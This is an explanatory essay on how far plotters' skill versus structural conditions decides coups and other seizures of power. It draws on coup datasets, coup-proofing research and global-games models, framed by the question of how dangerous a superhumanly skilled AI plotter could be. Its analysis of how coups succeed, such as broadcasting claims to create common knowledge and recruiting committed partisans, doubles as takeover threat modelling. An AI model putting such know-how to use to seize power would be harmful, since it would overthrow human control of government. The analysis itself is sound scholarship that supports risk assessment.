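# How much individual skill and structural conditions each decide attempts to seize power

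## What would it mean for skill, or circumstances, to decide a seizure of power?

A seizure of power is an attempt to take or keep control of a government outside the legal rules for holding office. Political scientists, economists and historians disagree about how much the success of an attempt depends on the people who make it and how much on the setting in which they make it. Artificial intelligence has given this disagreement practical importance. If success depends mostly on planning and persuasion, an AI system that does both better than any person could be dangerous even in a country where coups normally fail. If wealth, the organisation of the army and the reactions of thousands of other people matter more, the same system might gain little from its ability.

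### Coups, self-coups, consolidation and revolutions

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal, overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state apparatus to remove the sitting executive. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compares fourteen earlier studies and arrives at essentially this definition. Each part of the definition excludes some events. Nepalese police who rebelled against their officers over bad food committed a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008 was applying legal pressure. The Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 was a foreign intervention, but the Iranian coup of 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out, with the CIA in a supporting role.

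Powell and Thyne also define success, which requires the plotters to seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 held power for three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters installed the government they wanted. That would require knowing what the plotters wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy. Seven days is still a low threshold, so meeting it shows that plotters could take power but very little about whether they could keep it.

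In a self-coup, a leader already in office acts illegally to take or keep power beyond the legal limits. Powell and Thyne leave these events out. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, lists 147 of them between 1950 and 2022, and distinguishes them from slower takeovers by their suddenness and illegality. Zhu (2025), in *Leadership transitions and survival*, uses a narrower concept, the "autocoup", in which a leader stays past the constitutional term by means outside the constitution.

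Autocratic consolidation is the process by which a ruler removes the people and institutions that could check or replace them. It can take years, and many of its steps may be legal or nearly so. The dataset article *Incumbent takeovers* includes both fast and slow expansions of a leader's power, and lists 495 of them by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019.

A revolution overthrows a government through mass mobilisation from outside the state. The student protests that led South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, to resign in 1960 were a popular movement of this kind and not a coup, because nobody inside the government tried to seize power.

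These events call for different abilities. A coup plotter has to win over a small number of officers without those loyal to the government finding out. A ruler who is consolidating power has time, a budget and the law to work with, while a revolutionary has to bring crowds into the street. An estimate of how much skill matters in one setting needs further argument before it can be applied to the others.

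### Skill, conditions and position

Skill here means the plotters' planning ability, discipline and persuasiveness. Structural conditions are features of the setting that they cannot change in the short run, such as the country's wealth, type of regime, past coups and army organisation. Position is the office, rank and access a person has when the attempt begins.

A person's position is distinct from both their skill and the structural conditions they face. A chief of staff and a clerk in the same defence ministry live under the same regime, with the same army and the same history of coups. They may be equally clever, but only the chief of staff can order a brigade to the capital. Position does not have to reflect ability, since people also get it by birth, favour or luck.

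In *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), the Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov argued that personal traits affect events only as far as social conditions allow. During the Seven Years' War, Louis XV gave way to his mistress, Madame de Pompadour, and kept the general Soubise in his post after a humiliating defeat, which harmed France. Plekhanov remarked that the same weakness for women in the king's cook or groom would have had no historical significance. He applied the argument to talent as well. Before the Revolution opened the higher ranks, several of Napoleon's future marshals were sergeants or subalterns, and others were a barber, a dyer and a fencing master. Had the old order lasted, he argued, nobody would have suspected them of military genius.

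Position is often the product of earlier skill, since officers tend to be promoted partly for being good at something, so analysts need to be careful about when they assess each. An analyst who counts rank as skill credits the plotter's planning with results that came from the rank. Counting rank as structure hides the fact that people can acquire position, inherit it or receive it from someone else. With AI, skill and position can be completely separate. A system might plan better than any official while holding no authority, or a careless institution might give wide access to a mediocre one. Coup data offer limited help with the first case, because the definition of a coup requires that the plotters come from inside the state.

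### The great-man dispute

Writers have argued for five centuries about how much ability and circumstance each matter. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli estimated that fortune decides about half of human affairs and people direct the other half, "or perhaps a little less". He compared fortune to a river in flood, which nobody can stop but which does less damage if people have built banks and canals in fair weather. The ability to prepare in this way is part of what he called *virtù*, a mixture of competence and nerve.

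Machiavelli also argued that success depends on whether a person's way of acting suits the times. Two equally cautious men can meet opposite ends, because caution works in some periods and ruins people in others. Pope Julius II acted impetuously in everything and always succeeded, but Machiavelli thought he would have been ruined had he lived into a period that required patience. If that is right, neither boldness nor caution raises the chance of success everywhere. The ability to change one's method as the situation changes would help everywhere, but Machiavelli believed that people hardly ever have it, because they cannot go against their nature and will not give up a way of acting that has always worked.

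In his 1840 lectures, the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle treated the history of the world as at bottom the history of its great men. One reply is that the times produce the leaders they need. The Common Reader's *In defence of the Great Man Theory of history* quotes Carlyle's answer that some ages have called loudly for their great man and did "not find him when they called".

Plekhanov took the other side, though with large concessions. Had a bullet killed Bonaparte in Italy in 1796, he argued, some other general would have taken over France, because the propertied classes wanted order and politicians were already looking for a "good sword" to restore it. They had mentioned several others before Bonaparte. Plekhanov thought individuals could change particular features of events but not their general direction. Yet he granted that a more peaceful general might have kept power until his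 death instead of dying in exile on St Helena, and that the Bourbon kings would then not have returned. He also thought it quite likely that one Russian commander's indecision had saved Frederick II of Prussia.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the outcome in question is some general ruling France by about 1800 or Bonaparte's own attempt succeeding in November 1799. Plekhanov's argument is almost entirely about the first. A society can be almost certain to get a strongman even when each would-be strongman is unlikely to succeed, so someone who wants to know how dangerous a particular plotter is needs the odds for that plotter.

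The American philosopher Sidney Hook argued in *The Hero in History* (1943) that the answer depends on the moment. He held that the February 1917 revolution in Russia was inevitable, but that the October revolution depended on Lenin's personality and actions. New World Encyclopedia's *Sidney Hook* summarises his general view as being that one person can be decisive when a society is at a crossroads. Hook also distinguished two kinds of influential person, as a review in The Spectator (1945) explained. An "eventful" man matters for what he does, without having heroic qualities. The review's example is the emperor Constantine, whose conversion to Christianity had great effects whatever one thinks of him. An "event-making" man changes history through exceptional personal qualities. This distinction is close to the one between position and skill.

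In *The Impact of Personality on Politics*, the political scientist Fred Greenstein (1967) suggested a rough test for separating the effects of skill and circumstances in a given case. The test, which he called substitutability, is to imagine how the other people available would have performed in comparable circumstances. The more alike the imagined results, the less the actual person's character explains. Greenstein added that a skilled actor can alter the environment, so an analyst who takes conditions as fixed at one moment will underestimate what the actor contributed. This matters little for a coup that is over in two days, but a great deal for a ruler who spends ten years replacing judges and generals.

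### Three questions about skill

"How much does skill matter?" can mean at least three things:

- What share of the variation in past outcomes does skill explain?
- How much would a given gain in skill change the chance of one particular attempt?
- What would skill beyond the human range do?

The answers can differ widely, and a small model shows why. Its numbers are illustrative and come from no dataset. If an attempt has probability *p* of success, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A logistic model adds up influences on the log-odds scale, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1:

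log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *c* + 0.5 × *s*

Here *c* stands for conditions and position together, and *s* is skill, measured in standard deviations above the average plotter. In a normal distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. Each standard deviation of skill adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65.

| Chance with average skill | With one standard deviation more | With four standard deviations more |
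| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 62% | 88% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% |

The same gain in skill adds 12 percentage points to a plotter's chance of success if that chance starts at 50%, but only 3 points if it starts at 5%. Four standard deviations of skill turn the 50% chance into a strong one and multiply the 5% chance by more than five, though the plotter who started at 5% still fails nearly three times in four. On these numbers, an extraordinarily able plotter in the bad setting does worse than an average plotter in the good one. Raising a 5% chance to 50% by skill alone would take almost six standard deviations.

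Skill can explain a small share of past variation in outcomes and still matter greatly to a particular plotter. Suppose every attempt in a historical dataset would have an even chance of success under a plotter of average skill, and the attempts differ only in skill, which is normally distributed. Skill would then account for about 6% of the variance in outcomes, and luck for the rest, even though skill raises the chance of the plotter described earlier from 50% to 88%.

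Skill's share of the variance can shrink further even if an added unit of skill has the same effect on any one attempt. Suppose the people who get as far as launching a coup are much alike, mostly career officers who came through the same academies and promotion boards, so that skill varies among them only half as much. Skill's share then drops to about 1.5%. This is range restriction, in which a factor looks unimportant because it hardly varies in the data. Machiavelli's flexible man would be an extreme case. If almost nobody can change their method with the times, that ability explains almost nothing about the past, so the past gives almost no indication of how much it would help.

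So a factor can explain little of the record and still have a large effect outside the observed range, but it doesn't have to. In a normal distribution, roughly one person in 30,000 is at least four standard deviations above the average, so the odds would be about 60 to 1 against finding one such plotter in a dataset of 500 attempts. The figures of 88% and 28% depend on the assumption that the straight line in the model continues well past the data.

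Two alternative models agree with the original up to two standard deviations of skill. That is about as far as a modest dataset could test, so the historical record could not be used to choose between them. Beyond that, their predictions differ widely. In one, skill stops helping at two standard deviations because the plan is already as good as it can be, and the remaining failures come from things no plan controls. The 5% chance then rises to about 13% and stays there. In the other, each further standard deviation adds 1.0 to the log-odds instead of 0.5, perhaps because very high skill opens up approaches that ordinary plotters never consider. The 5% chance then becomes 51% at four standard deviations.

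The standard deviation may also be a poor unit of skill for a plotter that is not a person. It measures how people differ from one another, and skill as defined here combines planning, discipline and persuasiveness, which need not rise together in such a plotter. The model also holds the opponents' ability constant, though a government facing a much abler plotter might have abler defenders as well.

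### What the record of attempts leaves out

Even within the range of human skill, the historical record is a poor experiment because plotters choose when to act. Failure can mean prison, exile or death. Let *p* be the probability of success, *B* the value a plotter puts on success, and *C* how bad failure would be for them, with *B* and *C* both measured against staying quiet. Acting is worthwhile only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). This threshold is 50% if failure is as bad as success is good, and 75% if failure is three times as bad.

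A selection effect is the distortion that arises because people mainly attempt to seize power when they expect to succeed. In the illustrative model, it can completely hide the effect of skill on success rates. Suppose every plotter waits for a 50% chance of success. A plotter one standard deviation more able than average has that chance in conditions that would give the average plotter only 38%. If both act as soon as they reach the threshold, both succeed half the time, and their success rates show no effect of skill. Skill instead affects who attempts a coup and under what conditions. Selection can hide the effect of structural conditions on success rates in the same way.

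The cancellation is exact only if everyone judges their chances correctly and moves at the first opportunity. Real plotters are sometimes overconfident, and some strike because they expect to be arrested anyway. Selection therefore obscures the effect of skill by an amount that is hard to know, but that does not show that the effect is large.

The rules for recording coups also leave out some failures. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because the press often misses them and governments invent them to justify repression. A conspiracy that falls apart because its leader confided in the wrong colonel is therefore not counted as a failure, although knowing whom to confide in is a large part of skill. The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, includes conspiracies in its coup dataset alongside realised and unrealised coups, but it can list only those that somebody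 discovered. Powell and Thyne include civilian officials among the plotters, partly because civilians often start a coup and the army decides later whether to back it. In 1962, for example, the Senegalese prime minister Mamadou Dia failed to win enough military support. A list restricted to military plotters would omit such failures and so lean towards successes.

The opposite mistake is to infer skill from success. Plekhanov called this an optical illusion. Once Napoleon had become military ruler, no other general could show what he would have done in the role, so observers credit Napoleon personally with the effect of the social forces that brought him to power. The illustrative model suggests that the inference is weak. Among plotters who would each have an even chance of success if they had average skill, about 60% of the winners would be more skilled than the average plotter and about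 40% would be less skilled. To judge whether Napoleon was more able than the generals who never got the chance, a historian needs evidence of his ability from before he took power in November 1799, and the same kind of evidence about them.

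## Which conditions make coups likely, and likely to succeed?

### How often coups happen and succeed

Coup attempts are uncommon. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) finds coup activity in about 8% of countries in an average year. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu, 2024), which uses a narrower list of events, finds about 4%. About half of coup attempts succeed.

The current version of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* covers 1945 to early 2026. It includes conspiracies, as does the political scientist Patrick McGowan's 2003 count for sub-Saharan Africa, but Powell and Thyne leave them out.

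| Dataset | Successful | Failed | Plots only | Success, attempts | Success, all recorded plots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cline Center, world, 1945–2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 54% | 41% |
| Powell and Thyne, world, 1950–2010 | 227 | 230 | – | 50% | – |
| McGowan, Africa, 1956–2001 | 80 | 108 | 139 | 43% | 24% |

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* uses Cline data and reports 376 country-years with a successful coup and 463 with a failed one, a success rate of 45%. The 463 failures exceed the number of attempts the Cline Center lists, so they probably include some conspiracies.

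Even the lower rates are probably too high, because nobody can list the plots that were never discovered. If the true number of conspiracies were three times the Cline figure, plotters would have succeeded in 27% of plots instead of 41%. Some recorded plots, though, may never have been serious. Powell and Thyne rejected 167 events from earlier lists because nobody had openly moved against the executive. In one, in October 2000, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over a plot that might never have gone ahead.

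### What predicts an attempt

*Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990) argued that poor countries are much more prone to coups than rich ones, and that one coup makes another more likely. *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) re-estimated that model on data from 1960 to 2000. It estimated that doubling a country's income per head cuts the odds of a coup in a given year by about a quarter. Each coup in the previous ten years raises the odds by nearly 80%, so three coups raise them more than fivefold.

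Belkin and Schofer doubted that recent coups were a good measure of risk. When they wrote, neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for over thirty years, yet specialists considered Syria far more vulnerable because its rulers had restrained the army with patronage and rival forces, which France did not need. They therefore built an index of slow-moving conditions that combined the strength of civil society (measured by a count of international non-governmental organisations), the legitimacy of the political system (measured by how open and orderly political competition is), and whether a successful coup had occurred in the past decade. The quarter of country-years with the lowest risk scores had 7 coups and attempts, compared with 198 in the quarter with the highest scores, or about one every seven years per country.

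That is a very large difference, though the method exaggerates it somewhat. Belkin and Schofer chose the index's components partly because those components correlated with coups, then tested the index on the same period. They also found that a separate count of recent coups no longer predicted coups once they added the index to a fuller model, but the index already includes a measure of recent coups.

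By 2016 scholars had proposed about a hundred causes of coups, but studies used different control variables, so a finding could depend on which ones were chosen. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 of these causes with extreme bounds analysis, which checks whether a result holds when the other variables change. They used monthly data on 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, with 465 coups. Every regression included income, economic growth, democracy, and the country's history of coups. They then added the remaining factors in every combination of up to three, which took more than three million regressions. A factor passed if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effect lay on one side of zero.

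Most of the factors that Gassebner and colleagues tested as predictors of coups failed. Those that passed were slow economic growth, earlier coups, government crises, strikes, purges, repression, slow population growth, insecure property rights and a shortage of democratic neighbours. Civil war, a small population and the durability of the regime also passed in comparisons of different periods in the same country. Income, democracy and measures of coup-proofing failed, though Gassebner and colleagues warn that failing so strict a test does not show that a factor is irrelevant. Several of the factors that passed, such as strikes and government crises, are also signs of a government already in trouble. They help to show when an attempt is likely, but they don't explain why the country was vulnerable.

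The disagreement over income may be partly about how wealth affects the risk of coups. Powell (2012), in *Coups and Conflict*, studied 151 countries from the early 1960s to 2008. When he left military spending out of his model, moving from the 80th to the 20th percentile of national income raised the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 2.2% to 3.5%. When he included spending per soldier, income had no clear effect. Powell concluded that earlier studies had attributed an effect of military spending to income. But he also thinks that wealth matters because it pays for keeping soldiers content. If so, poverty still causes coups indirectly, by limiting what countries can spend on their soldiers.

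*Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study by students at the London School of Economics, reaches a similar view using data on 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. It finds that the army's existing influence in government is the strongest predictor of coups, more than six times as important as the next. Growth, inflation and poverty are weak predictors on their own, though rising poverty adds to the risk in regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features.

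### How accurate the forecasts are

Forecasters can rank countries by coup risk, but because coups are rare, they are bad at predicting where one will happen in a given year. When set to raise an alarm at any yearly risk above 8%, Belkin and Schofer's fullest model identified two thirds of coups and coup attempts, but 78% of its alarms were false. They tested the model on the same events they had used to fit it, which is easier than forecasting new ones.

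*Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (Predictive Heuristics, 2017) reports a harder test, on predictions for 2007 to 2016. Its combined models scored 0.73 for successful coups and 0.84 for failed attempts on the area under the ROC curve. A score of 0.73 means that, given one case with a successful coup and one without, the model assigns the higher risk to the case with the coup 73% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. On a second measure, which roughly averages the share of alarms that are correct, the models scored only 0.04 for successful coups and 0.03 for failed attempts, so on average about 24 in 25 alarms for a successful coup were false.

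More recent models have predicted some important coups. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024), in *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, report that their machine-learning model gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020–23 without having been trained on them. Accuracy also requires avoiding false alarms, since a model that predicted coups everywhere would miss none. The LSE students' model flagged Burkina Faso before its 2022 coups because nine of the ten past cases most similar to the country's situation had led to a coup. It missed the assault on the US Capitol in 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings in 2023, both of which began with crowds rather than soldiers. The students conclude that a model can identify dangerous conditions but can't predict the date of a coup.

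Human forecasters face the same difficulty. In 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa in the next six months?* The 95 people who answered jointly put the chance at 28%. An elite army unit then seized power in Madagascar. One event cannot show whether 28% was too low, but the forecast shows how uncertain they were even when the question covered a whole continent.

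These forecasts all predict whether a coup will happen, but not who would win if one began. A model can predict successful coups fairly well just by predicting attempts, because attempt rates differ between countries far more than success rates do.

### What predicts success once a coup begins

In Zhu's figures for 1950 to 2023, military regimes had about 17 coup attempts per 100 country-years and democracies about 2. But the attempts succeeded at similar rates, 48% against military regimes and 52% against democracies. Across all regime types, the success rate ranged from 44% to 56%, which is no wider than chance would produce with this many attempts.

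Zhu takes the even success rates as evidence that plotters wait for good odds, the selection effect described earlier. To correct for it, he uses two linked equations. One estimates the chance of a coup attempt in a given country and year, and the other estimates the chance that an attempt succeeds. He links them because unmeasured causes of attempts may also affect their outcomes. Regime type and economic performance help predict attempts. In the fuller of his two versions of the model, nothing he measured clearly predicts success.

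This null result is hard to interpret. It could arise because plotters are careful, or because outcomes depend mostly on luck or on things Zhu did not measure. He estimates the strength of the link between the two equations at 0.90 in one version and 0.39 in the other, but his text gives 0.71 and calls it statistically insignificant. His correction also depends on past coups affecting whether officers try again but not whether they win. That may be wrong, since officers who have lived through a coup could have learned from it.

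Powell used the same kind of model with detailed data on armies, and found conditions that do affect success. The clearest is the number of separate ground forces. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile on this measure lowers the estimated chance of success from 77% to 22%. On a broader index of rival forces, the chance falls from 69% to 36%. These effects are large, but the samples are small, with 141 attempts for one measure and 83 for the other, and both effects pass only a lenient test of statistical significance. Neither measure had a clear effect on the number of attempts.

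### How coup-proofing works

Coup-proofing refers to the measures rulers take to make coups harder. Some aim to make soldiers less willing to rebel, through better pay, equipment or promotion for loyal groups, and others aim to make them less able to. The most studied measure of the second kind is counterbalancing, in which the ruler sets up presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the army's command.

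James Quinlivan's 1999 article *Coup-Proofing* describes how rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia combined several measures to prevent coups. They gave the most sensitive posts to relatives and members of their own community, built a second armed force beside the regular army, and maintained several security agencies that watched one another. Saddam Hussein, for instance, relied on both Sunnis from his home region and the Republican Guard.

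Powell's example is Mobutu Sese Seko, who took power in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) in 1965. Mobutu first tried to build a professional army and sent hundreds of officers to Western military schools. In 1966 the high command pressed him into dismissing his prime minister. He then changed course, promoted officers by ethnicity and increased the number of separate armed forces. By 1980 Zaire ranked in the top tenth of countries on Powell's measures of rival forces. Mobutu ruled for more than thirty years. Steven Metz, an American analyst, wrote in 1996 that these forces had kept coup attempts from succeeding but had not prevented them. Powell points out that some of Metz's "attempts" were plots nobody carried out.

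*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found the same pattern using new data on security forces around the world and sixteen case studies. Counterbalancing makes attempts less likely to succeed but does not make them rarer, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. De Bruin explains in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021) that such forces breed resentment in the regular army and make a coup more likely to turn into civil war. The finding that counterbalancing affects success but does not reduce attempts helps explain why coup-proofing failed Gassebner and colleagues' test, which counted attempts regardless of outcome.

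Surprisingly, counterbalancing does not deter plotters, even though it lowers their chances of success. If they acted only when the odds were good, counterbalancing would reduce the number of attempts without changing the success rate. One possible explanation is that soldiers resent counterbalancing, which gives them a new motive just as their chances fall. Another is that rulers counterbalance where they already expect coup attempts, which would hide any deterrent effect. Belkin and Schofer did find more counterbalancing in countries with higher structural risk. Plotters may also misjudge whether the guard will fight.

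De Bruin also investigated whether these rival forces defeat coups mainly by making it hard for plotters in different units to coordinate or by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. She found that resistance mattered more. This bears on the question of skill because a better organiser might get round a communication problem, but guards whose jobs and standing depend on the ruler have something to lose however good the plan is.

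In Powell's estimates, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of military spending per soldier lowers the yearly chance of a coup attempt from 3.3% to 1.9%. Higher spending also makes attempts less likely to succeed. Purges showed no reliable benefit. In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi filled the army with members of his own Kalenjin group, and in 1982 the air force, still mostly Luo and Kikuyu, attempted a bloody coup that failed.

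### What the conditions leave unexplained

The measured conditions probably leave well over half of the variation in coup outcomes unexplained. As a rough calculation, suppose half of all attempts faced the weaker level of rival forces in Powell's index, with a 69% chance of success, and half faced the stronger level, with a 36% chance. The difference between the groups would account for about 11% of the variance in outcomes. The same calculation for the number of ground forces, where the chances are 77% and 22%, gives about 30%. Several conditions together might explain more, but these are among the strongest that researchers have found, and estimates from small samples tend to shrink when other researchers repeat the work.

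This remainder reflects more than skill. Most of the data describe a country over a whole year, so they leave out the loyalty of the brigade nearest the palace and the rank of the plotters. Zhu counts thirteen attempts in Venezuela, all of which failed, and thirteen in Haiti, of which nine succeeded. If every attempt had an even chance of success, the probability of thirteen straight failures would be about 1 in 8,000. Something about Venezuela or the people who kept trying there made success less likely, and the standard variables do not capture it. The data also leave out the defenders' ability, and some of the remainder is luck.

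The opposite error is also possible. Rulers who promote officers for loyalty end up with less competent ones, so part of the apparent effect of coup-proofing may come from a shortage of able plotters.

In May 1979, Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings attempted a coup in Ghana, failed, and faced execution. About three weeks after the attempt, mutinous soldiers freed him, and he overthrew the government the same day. A yearly dataset would show almost identical conditions for both attempts, and Rawlings is very unlikely to have become much more skilled in three weeks. But other soldiers had already rebelled by the time of his second attempt.

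## What decides a coup once it has begun?

After mutineers freed Jerry Rawlings in June 1979, the rest of Ghana's officers had to decide whether to join, resist or wait. Most coups reach a similar point within hours, because the plotters are few and most of the armed forces have not promised to support them. Scholars have compared what happens next to three things, and skill would play a different part in each: a battle, an election and a coordination game, in which each person wants to make the choice they expect most others to make.

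### Battle, election or coordination game?

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) is the best-known statement of the battle view. According to the historian Danny Orbach in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), Luttwak stresses secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical judgement, and assumes that the more competent side is likely to win. If Luttwak is right, planning and discipline decide most coups.

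Many coups involve hardly any fighting. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* notes that the army used no tanks in Thailand's coup of May 2014. Orbach explains that both sides belong to the same nation and hope to govern it afterwards, so they hold back, and the losing side usually surrenders or flees.

On the election view, undecided officers back the side they agree with. A historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the July 1944 plot against Hitler was the country's "last ballot", in which only the generals had a vote and almost all of them chose Hitler. If so, plotters need to convince other officers that their cause is just, or at least better than the government's.

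The political scientist Naunihal Singh rejects both views in *Seizing Power* (2014). He assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers' sake. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that they were reluctant to endanger their men for a lost cause or to have them fire on fellow soldiers.

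Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game. Officers join the side that they think most other officers will join, so the less popular side can win. The plotters need to convince everyone that they have already won, not that their cause is just. Singh calls this "making a fact". A broadcast claim that the whole army has joined the coup can become true because officers believe it.

The interviews are good evidence of how these officers remember their decisions, though those who ended up on the losing side had a reason to say they had followed the others. The statistical evidence is weaker. In a review also titled *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) objects that it rests on two correlations: attempts succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when the country's earlier coups succeeded. Either correlation could have another cause. Senior officers may command more force, and a run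 of successful coups may mean that the country's governments are weak. The second correlation, if it is real, also undermines Zhu's correction for selection, which assumes no such link.

### One officer's choice

In a simple version of the game, with illustrative numbers, an officer who joins the coup gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it fails. An officer who stays out loses 1 if it succeeds, perhaps through a stalled career, and nothing if it fails.

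| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer joins | +1 | −3 |
| Officer stays out | −1 | 0 |

Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance of success. Joining is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, or 4*p* − 3, and staying out is worth −*p*. Joining is better if 4*p* − 3 is greater than −*p*, which is true when *p* is above 60%.

Suppose that every officer faces this choice and that the coup will succeed if 40% of them join. If each expects all the others to join, they all join because they are certain of success, and the coup succeeds. If each expects the others to stay out, nobody joins and it fails. The officers, their weapons and their opinions of the government are the same in both cases.

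The example also shows why political beliefs might matter as little as Singh's officers said. Suppose an officer detests the plotters and counts their victory as a loss of 2, whether or not he joins them. If the coup succeeds, he ends up at −1 if he joined and −3 if he stayed out. Joining leaves him 2 better off after a success and 3 worse off after a failure, so he still joins once the chance of success passes 60%. His opinion of the plotters doesn't affect his choice because he cannot change the result alone.

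An officer's own preference still matters if he commands the one brigade near the palace, because his choice may decide the outcome. It also matters if he objects to taking part, for instance because it means breaking an oath. If he counts breaking the oath as a loss of 1, the chance of success he needs before joining rises from 60% to 80%. If he counts it as a loss of more than 2, he will stay out even when the coup is certain to succeed. So the election view could be right about a few pivotal or deeply committed people in a coup where most officers are following the crowd.

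### When officers are unsure how strong the government is

The game has two possible outcomes and does not determine which will occur. Economists avoided this problem by assuming that each officer has slightly different information about the government's strength. They call such models global games.

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) sets out the standard version. A participant loses *c* by joining an attack and gains 1 if the government falls, so the net payoff is 1 − *c* after a success and −*c* after a failure. Staying out yields 0. Joining is therefore worthwhile for someone who believes the chance of success is at least *c*. The officer in the example above has *c* = 0.6.

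The government's strength is the share of officers who would have to join the coup to bring it down. A government of strength 0 or less falls even if no one joins, and one of strength above 1 survives even if everyone does. If everyone knows the strength exactly and it lies between 0 and 1, the coup can succeed because officers expect it to succeed, or fail because they expect it to fail.

Suppose instead that each officer has a private estimate of the government's strength, which may be a little too high or too low. Morris and Shin (2000) show in *Global Games* that games of this kind often have a single outcome. An officer whose estimate suggests that the government is collapsing will join whatever the others do. An officer with a slightly higher estimate expects such officers to join and so joins too, and the reasoning spreads upwards. Officers with very high estimates stay out whatever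 happens, and the same reasoning spreads down from them. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and only officers whose estimates fall below it join.

The position of the cutoff follows from the beliefs of an officer whose estimate is exactly on it. That officer has no idea how this estimate ranks among everyone else's, so the share of officers with lower estimates, who will all join, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. Let *s* be the strength of the strongest government that falls. The coup succeeds if the share who join reaches *s*, and the chance of that is 1 − *s*. An officer on the cutoff is indifferent between joining and staying out, so this chance must equal *c*:

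1 − *s* = *c*, and therefore *s* = 1 − *c*

With *c* at 0.6, governments weaker than 0.4 fall and stronger ones survive. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives the full solution for estimates that are equally likely to be wrong by any amount up to some limit. If the limit is 0.05, officers join when they estimate the government's strength at below 0.39. Everyone then joins against a government of strength 0.34, and nobody does against one of strength 0.44. A small difference in strength can therefore decide whether everyone joins or nobody does, which fits the observation that coups are seldom fought to the end.

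### What could plotters change?

In this model, promising officers a larger reward has a limited effect. Suppose the plotters convince everyone that the reward for joining a successful coup is 2 instead of 1. The officer in the example would then join at a 50% chance of success instead of 60%, so *c* falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Governments of strength 0.4 to 0.5, which would have survived, now fall. The promise doesn't change the outcome for weaker governments, which would have fallen anyway, or for stronger ones, which still survive. If governments were spread evenly between 0 and 1, doubling the reward would change the outcome of one attempt in ten.

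Plotters can also recruit people in advance. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) adds a group of committed partisans who attack whatever they expect others to do. If they make up a share *a* of the officers, the same reasoning as before gives a limit of 1 − *c*(1 − *a*). If a tenth of officers are committed, the limit rises from 0.40 to 0.46. It rises by 0.06 rather than 0.10 because, against a government right at the limit, four in ten of those recruits would have joined anyway.

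| Situation | Strongest government that falls |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point, *c* = 0.6 | 0.40 |
| A tenth of officers committed in advance | 0.46 |
| Reward for joining doubled, *c* = 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Both of these | 0.55 |
| Every officer certain that all the others will join | 1.00 |

The last row shows that governments with strengths between 0.4 and 1 would fall if everyone attacked, but survive because no officer can count on the others to join. Angeletos and colleagues similarly point out that some governments that always survive when information is private could have collapsed if everybody had known exactly how strong those governments were.

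This is why a broadcast might achieve more than many private conversations. According to a review on the political science site Good Authority, Singh draws on the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An officer who hears on national radio that the army has joined the coup knows that other officers were listening too, while one who hears it privately still wonders what the others have heard. The single-outcome result also depends on officers having little shared information at the start. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* attributes this condition to the economist Christian Hellwig. A public announcement that everyone believes can give officers enough shared information to make both self-fulfilling outcomes possible again.

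The ability to create common knowledge could therefore matter much more than the ability to win people over one at a time. But an announcement works only if everyone believes it, and the government can make announcements too. The government's other defences can backfire. Lukyanov notes that a heavy police presence may suggest the ruler is afraid. In his model, when people's private information is accurate, no government gains from intervening more forcefully, because doing so adds to the cost without improving what people believe.

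There is little direct evidence that real officers behave this way. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* cites laboratory experiments in which people only partly followed the predictions of global games. It also fits a version of the model to coup data and estimates how many coups would have succeeded under other conditions. Making people's private information one standard deviation more reliable raises the number of successful coups only from 173 to 173.4. A change in government strength of typical size for the data raises it to about 200.

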